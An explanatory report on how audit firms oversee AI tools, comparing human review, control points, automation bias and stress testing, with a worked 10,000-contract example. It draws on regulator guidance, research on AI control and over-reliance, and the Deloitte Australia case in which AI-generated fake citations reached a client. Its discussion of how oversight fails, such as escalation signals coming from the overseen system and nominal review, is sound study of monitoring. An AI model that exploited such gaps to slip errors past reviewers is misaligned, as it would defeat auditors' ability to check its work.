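# Overseeing AI that carries out audits: how the main control methods compare

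## What an AI-driven audit is and how it can go wrong

In an AI-driven audit, AI gathers evidence, tests it or proposes conclusions, while a person signs the opinion. The most familiar kind is the audit of accounts, in which an outside firm examines the financial statements prepared by a company's managers. This gives investors and lenders, who cannot inspect the books, some reason to trust the statements. The auditors collect evidence (contracts, invoices, bank confirmations, the company's own records) and look for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough, alone or together, to change a decision that a reader of the accounts might make. A company that books three years of service fees in the first year has misstated its revenue, but whether the misstatement is material depends on its size and the circumstances.

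No audit team can check everything, and auditing standards do not require it. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. They usually judge where errors are most likely, test some of the items there and draw a conclusion about the whole. The firm then issues its opinion, and a named person signs it. In the United Kingdom that person is a Responsible Individual, a member of the firm authorised to sign audit reports on its behalf.

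### Where AI now does audit work

In an audit of accounts, a tool can go through thousands of sales contracts and pick out those whose terms make revenue hard to record correctly. An audit of compliance controls examines an organisation's own safeguards, such as the rule that employees lose access to the payment system on the day they leave. A tool can check this rule by comparing every leaver's last day with the access log. In an audit of an AI model, an AI agent can put thousands of test questions to the model and sort the answers to check the developer's claim that the model refuses dangerous requests.

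The use of AI in financial audits has expanded quickly. In 2024, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, interviewed audit firms about generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that the firms used it mainly for administration and research, and that some did not allow it in audit procedures. The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write audit documentation. The FRC expected systems that can coordinate several tasks by themselves to appear in audits soon.

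KPMG (2026) announced in November that it had rolled out a platform of AI agents to more than 125 audit teams in the United States and 500 worldwide. The agents draft risk assessments, analyse every transaction in selected areas and automate parts of control testing, and auditors review the results. KPMG aims to use the platform in all its private-company audits in 2027 and to introduce it in phases for public companies. These figures come from a product announcement, and they count audit teams rather than the share of audit work the agents do.

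### One prompt or many steps

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text and generates new text in response to a prompt. In the simplest use, an auditor gives it a lease, asks for a summary and reads the answer, so there is only one output and one occasion to check it.

An agentic system works towards a goal over several steps without a person instructing it at each one. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes how such systems usually operate, with one language model acting as the orchestrator. It interprets the auditor's goal, may design a programme of work, passes tasks to other components (a search engine, a calculator, a second language model), combines their results and determines whether another round is needed. The auditor, as the human in the loop, directs, authorises or reviews the system's work while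 it runs, often only at fixed control points.

Each of those steps can introduce a fault that carries into later steps. If the orchestrator leaves out part of the goal, the result will be wrong even if every component does its own task well. On a long job, the system may have to compress its earlier instructions to fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once, and after several compressions the goal can drift from what the auditor asked for. The FRC also describes faults that arise only when components are combined. A small error can grow as it passes through successive components, and two components can read the same term differently, as when one takes "contract value" to include sales tax and the other does not. Designers can reduce these risks by fixing the sequence of steps in advance, but this makes the system less flexible.

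### A worked example: 10,000 contracts

One of the FRC's illustrations describes a tool of this more restricted kind, which helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test. The tool splits each contract into indexed passages, and a language model extracts those that may indicate risk. Some indicators are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a very long term. Others need evaluation, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods at once or over time, and the model uses a separate prompt for each of these. A calculator turns the results into a risk score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a set threshold. The tool can also refer a doubtful judgement to a person, which is known as escalation. The firm in the illustration does not require its auditors to check the tool's classification of each contract.

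Suppose such a tool screens 10,000 contracts, and the company has recorded revenue wrongly for 200 of them. The tool misses 10% of those 200 and flags 5% of the other 9,800, and the auditors test only the contracts it flags. All these numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue wrongly recorded | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Revenue correctly recorded | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
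| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The 20 wrong contracts that the tool doesn't flag are misses, and the miss rate is the share of real errors missed, here 10%. The 490 sound contracts that it flags are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged, here 5%. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, nearly three in four flags are false because sound contracts far outnumber wrong ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a tool that flagged nothing would classify 98% of the contracts correctly, compared with 94.9% for this tool.

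The tool still finds far more errors than random selection would. Auditors who picked 670 contracts at random would expect to find about 13 with errors, against 180 with the tool. But a random sample also lets auditors estimate the error rate in the whole population. Thirteen errors in 670 random contracts suggest a rate of about 2%. Tests on the flagged contracts support no such estimate for the other 9,330, because the tool rated those as lower risk and nobody checks any of them. The auditors in the example do not know that the tool missed 20 errors, and their working papers would look much the same if it had missed 2 or 200.

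How much the missed errors matter depends on the amounts involved. Twenty small errors may be far too small to make the accounts misleading, but if one of the twenty involves a large contract, the accounts could be materially wrong. Revenue is a reasonable area to worry about. The FRC found fault with the audit of revenue in 24% of the 2025/26 inspections that covered it, up from 19% a year earlier, and revenue has been one of the two areas with the most findings for several years. Those findings concern auditors' work in general and are not evidence about AI tools.

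### The FRC's three risks

The FRC sorts the risks that AI poses to audit quality into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology. It leaves aside cybersecurity, cost and the gradual loss of human expertise, which can harm a firm without lowering the quality of a particular audit.

Deficient output means the tool's result is itself wrong or incomplete. The FRC lists five deficiencies for language models, shown here with invented examples from a contract review.

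| Deficiency | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fabricated information | The tool cites clause 14 of a contract that ends at clause 12. |
| Omission | Absence of information that belongs in the output | A summary leaves out the customer's right to a refund. |
| Distortion | Misrepresentation of meaning, emphasis or implications | A bonus that depends on a sales target appears as a fixed fee. |
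| Faulty reasoning | Unsupported or illogical arguments or conclusions | The customer paid for three years in January, so the tool concludes that the company had earned three years' revenue in January. |
| Inconsistency | Contradiction within an output, or with earlier outputs for no good reason | The same refund clause counts as high risk in one contract and as harmless in the next. |

Omissions are harder to catch than invented clauses. A reader can look up clause 14 and find that it does not exist, but an omission leaves nothing to look up, so only someone who rereads the contract will notice it. Omissions are therefore a likely source of the 20 misses.

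The FRC traces the deficiencies to limits of language models: they depend on training data, have finite capacity, can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and lack any real understanding of meaning. People dispute the last point, but fluent text can be wrong either way. Other causes lie outside the model. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo, which contains outdated facts. In another, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. Because the auditor didn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, its overall assessment may be too favourable.

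Misuse of output occurs when the tool produces a good result but the auditor uses it wrongly. The FRC gives the example of a tool that finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor mistakes the output for a summary of the contracts as a whole, and so never looks for other obligations that the company should have provided for. In the 10,000-contract example, the equivalent mistake is to assume that the 9,330 contracts the tool did not flag are sound, when the tool has only sorted them by risk and has not tested them.

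A non-compliant methodology is a fault in the firm's own audit methods. The tool works as designed and the auditors use it as instructed, but the audit falls short of the standards because the firm has overestimated what the procedure can do. AI makes this mistake easier because a tool that covers every contract seems to offer stronger evidence than a test of 60, even though it may reveal much less about each contract than an auditor learns by tracing one sale through to delivery and payment. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two numerically and leaves the matter to professional judgement. It also allows a firm to tolerate a higher risk of deficient output from a tool if the procedure as a whole leaves less risk in the audit than the alternatives would.

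A more accurate model therefore addresses only part of the problem. Cutting the misses from 20 to 5 would not stop an auditor from misreading the output or correct a manual that overstates it.

The FRC's categories do not show how often these problems occur in real audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced the guidance, states that the regulator was not responding to deficiencies it had found. In 2025, a large accounting firm in Australia produced a government report containing invented quotations and false references, apparently generated by AI. The firm refunded part of its fee, according to Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility Issues Introductory Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use*. The report was not an audit, but it shows that hallucinations can get past an accounting firm's checks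 and reach a client.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms people often use interchangeably for the measures that guard against such failures. Control is operational. It acts before or while a system runs and aims to prevent failure. Examples are a rule that blocks any output without a citation and a requirement that an auditor approve a step before the system continues. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to prevent the next one. One example is a regulator's inspection of a finished audit file.

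Some oversight comes early enough to help with prevention. Manheim and Homewood include in this category red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its weak points, and anomaly detection that alerts a person. They argue that neither prevents anything alone, because someone must also have a control to act on what the test or alert reveals.

Where one draws the boundary of the system also matters. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at its end. Managers can describe the inspector as overseeing the line or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. The same is true of an auditor who tests flagged contracts. For someone who relies on the accounts, the useful boundary is the auditor's signature, because an error the auditor finds before signing has misled no reader of the opinion, while one that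 an inspector finds a year later may have misled many. In the broad sense, a control method is any arrangement by which people try to keep an AI tool's errors out of the audit opinion or to uncover them, and it can operate before or after the signature.

Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time what is acceptable. A firm can specify that a contract longer than five years is a risk, but it is harder to list every circumstance in which a promised discount should reduce this year's revenue, so audit tools keep a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood warn that this person may add only the appearance of oversight if the system only has them tick a box. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

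### Who answers for the result

In the United Kingdom, the FRC states that "the human auditor is always accountable" and that its guidance does not change this. Firms and Responsible Individuals are responsible for the quality of the audit and for the use of AI tools in it, so a firm that overlooked the 20 contracts could not blame the tool. The guidance codifies good practice, but the underlying duty comes from the quality management standard ISQM (UK) 1, which requires a firm to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its people follow professional standards. Firms therefore often certify their tools, meaning they formally establish that a tool is fit for a stated use.

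The American position is less explicit. The firms that spoke to PCAOB staff in 2024 said that whoever uses a generative AI tool remains responsible for the work, and that supervisors must review it as diligently as any other. The staff were reporting the firms' own policies and noted that their document was not a rule. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, a guide for Californian accountants, describes AI audit tools as still largely subject to standards that predate them. In May 2026 the PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all of the rule-writing projects they had inherited. The one they kept monitors technology in audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), and Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) lists it as research.

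The PCAOB has since announced an enforcement unit for AI in audits, but US firms still have no standard written for their use of AI. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page for November 2026 lists one recently completed standard, an amended version of the quality control standard QC 1000 that takes effect on 15 December, and one recent proposal, on letters to underwriters. Neither is specific to AI. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that on 10 November the PCAOB announced five specialist enforcement units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit". According to *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units* (Umesh, 2026), this unit will assess the risks of superintelligence in public-company audits and support its appropriate use. Superintelligence normally means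 AI far beyond human ability, which describes none of the tools above, so the unit will probably deal with advanced AI more generally.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries adopt, published the first of four guides on AI tools in November 2026, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The guide explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones. The other three, on checks before deployment, use and oversight during an audit, and monitoring afterwards, are due in 2027.

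## Human review of AI output

Since a person answers for the audit, the natural safeguard is for a person to check the tool's output. The FRC distinguishes review from oversight. Review means examining a tool's final output, such as a finished list of high-risk contracts. Oversight happens while an agentic tool is still working, at control points the firm has chosen. A control point might come when an intermediate result is ready, when the tool is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a fixed amount of time. The auditor can then check the work so far, allow the tool to continue, or choose its next step. Manheim and Homewood would call this kind of oversight "control", because it can stop errors before they do harm.

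Oversight can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. The contract tool extracts clauses and then evaluates them, so an auditor could look through a batch of extracts before the tool scores anything. Review comes later but covers the result that the audit will use. In both cases, the FRC expects reviewers to be competent to spot the tool's likely faults. They should ask whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know of the company. They use professional judgement to decide how far to go. A light review may be enough for a tool that did well in tests, but auditors may need a heavier one when they write their own prompts, because the firm can't test those prompts in advance.

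### Levels of human involvement

In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. The toolkit is non-binding, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) notes, and it covers regulated financial firms in general. Its four levels of human involvement, set out in a Mondaq bulletin, are still useful for describing audit tools. The audit examples here are invented.

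| Level | What the AI system can do | Example from an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act alone, and a person uses or ignores its output at will. | The tool suggests contracts worth testing, and the auditor picks the sample. |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves. | The tool drafts letters asking customers to confirm what they owe, and sends each one after the auditor approves it. |
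| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves. | The tool sends the letters at five o'clock unless the auditor stops it. |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement. | The tool drops low-scoring contracts from the sample, and nobody looks at them. |

IOSCO's "human-in-the-loop" is narrower than the FRC's term, which does not depend on a person approving each action.

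One tool can operate at several of these levels. In the 10,000-contract example, auditors test each of the 670 flagged contracts, so a person is responsible for every conclusion about them. The tool excludes the other 9,330 from the sample without anyone approving the decision. A firm could truthfully say that the procedure has a human in the loop even though no person looks at 93% of the contracts.

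The levels describe who has the power to decide, not how well that person uses it. IOSCO cautions that human overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some of what a system does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says that adding a human to automated decision-making does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

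### The argument for review

The argument for relying on human review is that all AI tools make mistakes, but a mistake harms readers of the accounts only if it reaches the audit opinion, and a qualified auditor who checks the output will catch the mistakes that matter. On this view, a firm can safely use an imperfect tool as long as someone reviews its work. Audit firms have long handled junior staff's work this way.

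Human review catches an error only if the reviewer sees the material that contains it, can judge that material without the tool, has enough time to do so and is willing to overrule the tool. If each condition held for nine errors in ten, independently of the others, review would catch about two thirds of the errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice the conditions are probably linked, because a reviewer who is short of time is also more likely to defer to the tool.

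### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the auditors in the contract example review the 670 flagged contracts perfectly. They clear the 490 false alarms and confirm the 180 errors, but they find none of the 20 misses, because the AI did not flag those contracts. Reviewing flagged contracts can only remove contracts from the list. If the auditors wrongly clear one in ten of the 180 real errors, the number of undetected errors rises from 20 to 38.

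To find the contracts that the tool missed, someone has to read some of those it did not flag. Suppose the auditors draw 59 of the 9,330 unflagged contracts at random. Each missed contract has about a 0.6% chance (59 in 9,330) of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of the 20 missed contracts is roughly (1 − 59/9,330)^20, or 88%, so the auditors have about a 12% chance of drawing at least one.

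| Unflagged contracts checked at random | Chance that at least one of the 20 misses is among them |
|---|---|
| 59 | 12% |
| 300 | 48% |
| 1,300 | 95% |

If a sample of 59 contains no errors, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the unflagged contracts are wrong. But 5% of the 9,330 unflagged contracts is about 466, so this is weak assurance. Even a tool that had missed half of the 200 errors would pass this check about 53% of the time.

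The larger check takes a lot of work, since 1,300 contracts is nearly twice the number that the tool flagged. On average it would find only about three of the 20 errors the tool missed, but auditors would learn that the tool misses errors and roughly how many, and they could then widen the search. This assumes that reviewers recognise an error when they read a contract that contains one. Auditors could instead start with the largest unflagged contracts, where a mistake would do the most damage, but they would learn less about the rest.

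The firm in the FRC's contract illustration relies on checks that take less work. Its auditors consider whether the output as a whole fits their understanding of the company, and they watch for signs of problems while testing the flagged contracts. These checks could expose a broad failure, such as the tool flagging nothing from a division known for complicated deals, but they are much less likely to expose 20 errors scattered across thousands of ordinary contracts.

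The tool in that illustration also passes doubtful judgements to a person. Shankar, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, objects to relying on such signals of doubt because they come from the system that people are supposed to oversee. If the tool assigns high confidence to a wrong judgement, it will not pass that judgement to a person. The EDPS also says it is a mistake to assume that systems will hand control to people when a case is unusual.

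### Judging without the tool

The output does not show what the AI left out, so a reviewer may need an independent view to compare it with, as the FRC suggests. That can mean reading the source when checking a summary, or drawing up one's own list when checking a list of risks.

It helps for reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the tool's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, reviews earlier research on how people use automated advice and reports that they over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Researchers call techniques like this cognitive forcing. An audit team could apply the idea by classifying 30 contracts by hand before opening the tool's scores.

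This presumes that auditors can still do the work unaided, and experience in other professions gives some reason for doubt. Doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies detected abnormalities at a lower rate after the tool was taken away (Rogelberg, 2025). Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites those experiments as evidence that people can lose the understanding they need to oversee AI.

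Auditing may be especially exposed, because junior auditors learn judgement by doing the routine tasks that firms are now automating. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that automating a task will also lower auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgement in later tasks. Their paper is a proposal for two experiments, so this is still a hypothesis.

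Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of understanding for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent examiner picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, as in a thesis defence. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. An audit firm could do the same by asking the person who reviewed a contract to explain, without the AI tool, why the company should spread the revenue over three years. The proposal is untested, and a good explanation of one contract would not show that the reviewer had read the others.

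### Time and the board minutes

AI can produce or sort material far faster than people can read it. If an auditor needs half an hour for each contract, reading the 670 flagged contracts takes 335 hours and the random check of 1,300 takes another 650. Reading all 9,330 unflagged contracts would take 4,665 hours, well over two years' work for one person.

Software development may show how human review will change as the volume of AI output grows. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. Fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code, so the figures don't prove that review has become worse. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic, another AI developer, expects human review to become the bottleneck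 if its staff can't check code as fast as its model writes it.

The FRC's illustration of a tool that summarises board minutes shows how thorough review affects the time saved. Auditors read a company's board minutes to learn about events that might affect the accounts, such as a lawsuit or a planned sale of a factory. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages. It then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year that no single meeting reveals, and combines the results. Its instructions require it to cite a passage for everything in the summary and to include any matter whose relevance is unclear.

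The firm's method still requires the auditor to read the minutes afterwards to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor must also look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what the team already knew or affects its assessment of risk.

Suppose the board met 12 times and each set of minutes is 20 pages long. At two minutes a page, the auditor needs eight hours to read them, with or without the tool, and reading the tool's summary adds a little more time. The tool can save time only on related work, such as taking notes, connecting a remark in March with a decision in October, and deciding what to follow up. It may also draw attention to something the auditor would have overlooked, so it is more likely to improve the quality of the audit than to save hours.

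An auditor could save much more time by skimming the minutes and trusting the summary, and a busy team has a strong incentive to do so, but this would remove the check on omissions. The firm in the illustration considered whether a more complex system might be good enough for auditors to skip the minutes. It concluded that current models might not be consistent enough and that having people read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence. Because a person reads everything, the firm can also tolerate more faults in the tool.

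With the contract tool, the firm makes the opposite choice. People cannot read 10,000 contracts, so the firm leaves most of them unread and relies on tests of the tool before its release. Full review is practical when there is little to read, but that is also when AI can save the least time.

### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Even a reviewer with the time and skill may trust the tool when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* describes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as an auditor accepting a wrong summary of a lease. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it, for example by treating the 9,330 unflagged contracts as sound.

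The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people discount good advice because it comes from a machine. Much of the experimental work on auditors has found this. In an early experiment, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted an estimate by a company's managers. According to Holmstrom and Peters, auditors relied less on the evidence when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

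More recent experiments suggest one reason. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) asked experienced auditors to assess a discount rate, which is used to convert future cash into today's value. The managers had chosen an aggressive rate that flattered the accounts, and a valuation specialist pointed this out. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same for every auditor. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI and whether the auditors had just written about their strongest or weakest professional skill.

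In an experiment described by Moone (2026) in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, auditors who had written about their weakest skill, often a digital one, were more likely to discount advice that relied heavily on AI and rated the specialist who gave it as less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice. A second experiment added a neutral group that wrote about their commute, and auditors who had written about a strength gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did. Participants came from several major Dutch audit firms and worked with pen and paper under supervision.

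The auditors who discounted the advice were more willing to accept the managers' aggressive figure, so distrust of the AI made them less sceptical of the company. Because the specialist's advice was always sound, the experiments can't show whether auditors who feel confident in their skills would also accept AI advice that was wrong. A firm that used the writing exercise to increase reliance on its tools might make auditors more likely to accept wrong advice as well as sound advice. The researchers' account for practitioners gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much the exercise would matter in a real audit.

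*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about fictional patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians made a judgement, received either an AI prediction or the result of a familiar dipstick test, and judged again. The two signals were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

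Most evidence of over-trust comes from fields other than auditing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions. Audit software therefore encourages acceptance if an auditor can accept a classification with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it.

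The same people can both follow incorrect AI advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the United States Military Academy with the general public. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and the rate of rejecting correct advice was about 45% in both. These figures depend on the task and on how often the advice is right, so they can't be used to predict how auditors would behave, but they do suggest that under-trust is a danger as well as over-trust.

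A general warning to be more sceptical may therefore lead auditors to reject wrong output, but it may also lead them to dismiss correct flags. In the contract example they would have some reason to dismiss flags, since nearly three in four are false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that frequent false alarms are a common reason why people stop using a tool's warnings. An auditor who has found 40 flagged contracts in a row to be sound may only glance at the next one. The same auditor may trust the unflagged contracts completely, because nothing in the daily work reveals the problems the AI missed.

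Reviewers need to match their trust in the tool to its reliability on each kind of item. If tests show that the tool reads refund clauses well but often misjudges when control of goods passes to the customer, auditors can concentrate on checking its judgments about control. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An auditor who signs the opinion has strong reasons to feel accountable, but someone more junior often reviews the tool's output.

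### Whether explanations help

One common proposal is for the tool to explain its outputs. The FRC suggests that an output might include the model's written account of its reasoning (its chain of thought), with references to the information it considered. This is mainly meant to keep auditors from misinterpreting the output. The contract tool does a version of this by showing which risk indicators it found in each contract.

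Research on whether explanations reduce over-reliance is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased it and another in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. In the contract example, if the tool cites clause 14 as a refund clause, the auditor can find the clause in seconds. But if it gives three fluent paragraphs on why a discount does not affect this year's revenue, checking them may take as long as working out the answer, and the auditor may be convinced without checking.

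A model generates its chain of thought in the same way as any other text, so the chain of thought can contain the same faults as the answer. It also may not describe how the model reached that answer. A neat argument for a classification therefore gives the auditor a reason to check certain clauses, but the evidence is in the clauses themselves.

Explanations help least with contracts that the tool should have flagged but did not, because nothing prompts an auditor to read an explanation for an unflagged contract. A firm could have the tool record, for every contract, which indicators it looked for and which passages it relied on to rule them out. Auditors could then do spot checks faster by going straight to those passages. But the record would not include a relevant side letter that the tool never read.

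### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The Australian government report with invented references came from Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to carry out an independent assurance review of the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The review led to a formal statement of assurance, though it was not an audit of accounts. Deloitte completed its 237-page final report in July 2025.

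The errors came to light because an outsider read the references. In August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a welfare academic's concerns. The department's *Documents released under FOI*, a set of emails and letters disclosed under freedom of information law, show that the report cited two works by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. She confirmed that neither existed. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title, to support a point about software design that had little to do with what he had written. Paoli (2025) reports that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

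Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department asked the firm to repay the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte sent a corrected version in September and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. In an apology letter the following month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

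That admission limits what the case can show about the quality of human review, because the proper review did not take place. The case does show how easily a required check can lapse. Anyone could have exposed the invented books by searching a library catalogue. The Carney citation was harder to catch because the author and journal were real. A reviewer would have had to look up the article to find that the title was false, and read it to see that it did not support the point. The tasks may also have seemed too clerical to deserve much attention. Deloitte has since faced similar allegations over a report for a government in Canada, according to Fortune (2025).

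The department had its own complaint about disclosure. It had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code but had not known that Deloitte also used it for the legal summary and the citations. Its officials therefore lacked one reason to check the citations closely when the report arrived in July. When Deloitte first apologised, it described the errors as poorly transcribed references and did not mention AI. The department learned the cause from a letter Deloitte had written to the Department of Finance.

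## Stress tests on edge cases

Deloitte's client learned about the invented references only after receiving the report. A firm can look for such faults earlier by testing its tool before any audit team relies on it. In a stress test, testers give the tool difficult inputs whose right answers they already know, and see where it fails. Many of these inputs are edge cases, which are rarer, more extreme or more ambiguous than the inputs the tool's designers had in mind. For the contract tool, an edge case might be a contract that mentions the customer's right to a refund only in a footnote to the price list.

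Ordinary accuracy testing measures how often the tool is right on typical cases. A tool can score well on this test and still fail on nearly every unusual contract, because the test contains so few of them. Random sampling of live work, such as reading 59 of the unflagged contracts, shows how the tool is performing on a particular client's work. But someone has to work out the right answer for each sampled contract, and the sample will seldom include rare problems. Stress testers can study rare problems because they put them in the test themselves. They also choose how many to include, so the failure rate in a stress test can't be taken as the failure rate in live work.

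### The FRC's four kinds of test case

The FRC suggests four kinds of case for testing a tool's output. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of case | What it is for | Example for the contract tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Checking normal use | A two-year service contract with a refund clause under its own heading |
| Edge | Checking rare or extreme inputs | A contract with six amendments, the last of which restores a refund right that the second removed |
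| Diverse | Finding weaknesses that nobody predicted | Contracts from shipping, software and construction companies, drafted by different law firms |
| Known weakness | Checking a fault that testers already suspect | A film licence, if the underlying model is known to handle licences badly |

People choose edge cases that they expect to be difficult, and these may not be the cases where a language model makes mistakes. An auditor would have no trouble with a price table that runs over two pages, but the tool splits contracts into passages and might separate a price from the condition printed beneath it. The FRC recommends diverse cases because these tools are opaque, which makes it hard to predict where they will do badly.

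In the FRC's contract illustration, the firm tests the language model with each prompt separately and then tests the whole tool. The separate tests help locate faults. If the tool overlooks a refund clause, the model may have failed to extract it, or may have extracted it but classified it as harmless. These faults need different fixes. Much of the output is text, so testers often have to judge its quality rather than mark it right or wrong. The FRC suggests structured criteria to keep those judgements consistent.

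### Building a test set for the contract tool

Testers could begin with 100 contracts from past audits that experienced auditors have read in full and found to be correctly recorded. The tool should flag few of these. If the test left these contracts out, a tool that flagged every contract would get a perfect score.

Next, the testers make copies and plant an error in each one. Such an error is called a seeded fault. In one copy they might add a right to a full refund within 12 months and leave the company's revenue entry as it was, so that the revenue is now wrong. They record what they changed and what the tool should do about it. Changing one thing per copy makes it clear which change the tool missed. The testers can then vary how they hide the same refund right:

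- under its own heading
- in a schedule at the back
- under another name, such as "credit for unused services"
- across two clauses, neither of which grants a refund by itself

The planted clause has to be in the text that the tool actually receives, or the tool can't find it. It also mustn't stand out for an irrelevant reason, such as a different typeface, or the tool may pass the test by detecting the typeface.

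Some clauses have no clear answer, and the tool should escalate these to a person. To find such clauses, testers could ask three auditors to classify a batch independently and keep the ones they disagree on. One might be a clause that lets the customer return goods "where commercially reasonable". The firm in the FRC's illustration also includes deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the tool escalates them. Testers should count escalations of clear clauses too, since a tool that escalated everything would pass this part of the test without saving any work.

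The last part of the set consists of paired inputs, which are two versions of a contract that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the customer's name, the date format or the order of two unrelated clauses. Both versions should get the same risk score. The testers don't need to know what that score should be, so they can use paired inputs even where experts disagree about it. However, a tool that makes the same mistake on both versions will pass. It therefore helps to add some pairs that differ in a word that matters, such as "may" and "may not" in a cancellation clause, which should get different scores.

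Language models can also give different answers to identical input. Testers should first run a few contracts several times to measure how much the score varies, and count a difference within a pair as a failure only if it exceeds that variation.

| Part of the test set | Size | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound contracts | 100 | Not flagged |
| Copies with one seeded fault | 100 | Flagged |
| Contracts with an ambiguous clause | 40 | Escalated |
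| Pairs with an irrelevant difference | 60 pairs | Same score for both |

The testers should report the results separately for each type of fault. A tool could find 90 of the 100 seeded faults and still miss all ten of the refund rights that were split across two clauses.

Testers should also withhold some cases from the developers. Developers who see a failure usually rewrite the prompt until the tool passes, but the new prompt may still fail on similar cases. Only cases the developers have never seen can show whether the fix generalizes.

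### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tool fails on a proportion *p* of some population of cases, and testers draw *n* cases from that population at random. The tool handles each case correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the testers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

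(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Random cases with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
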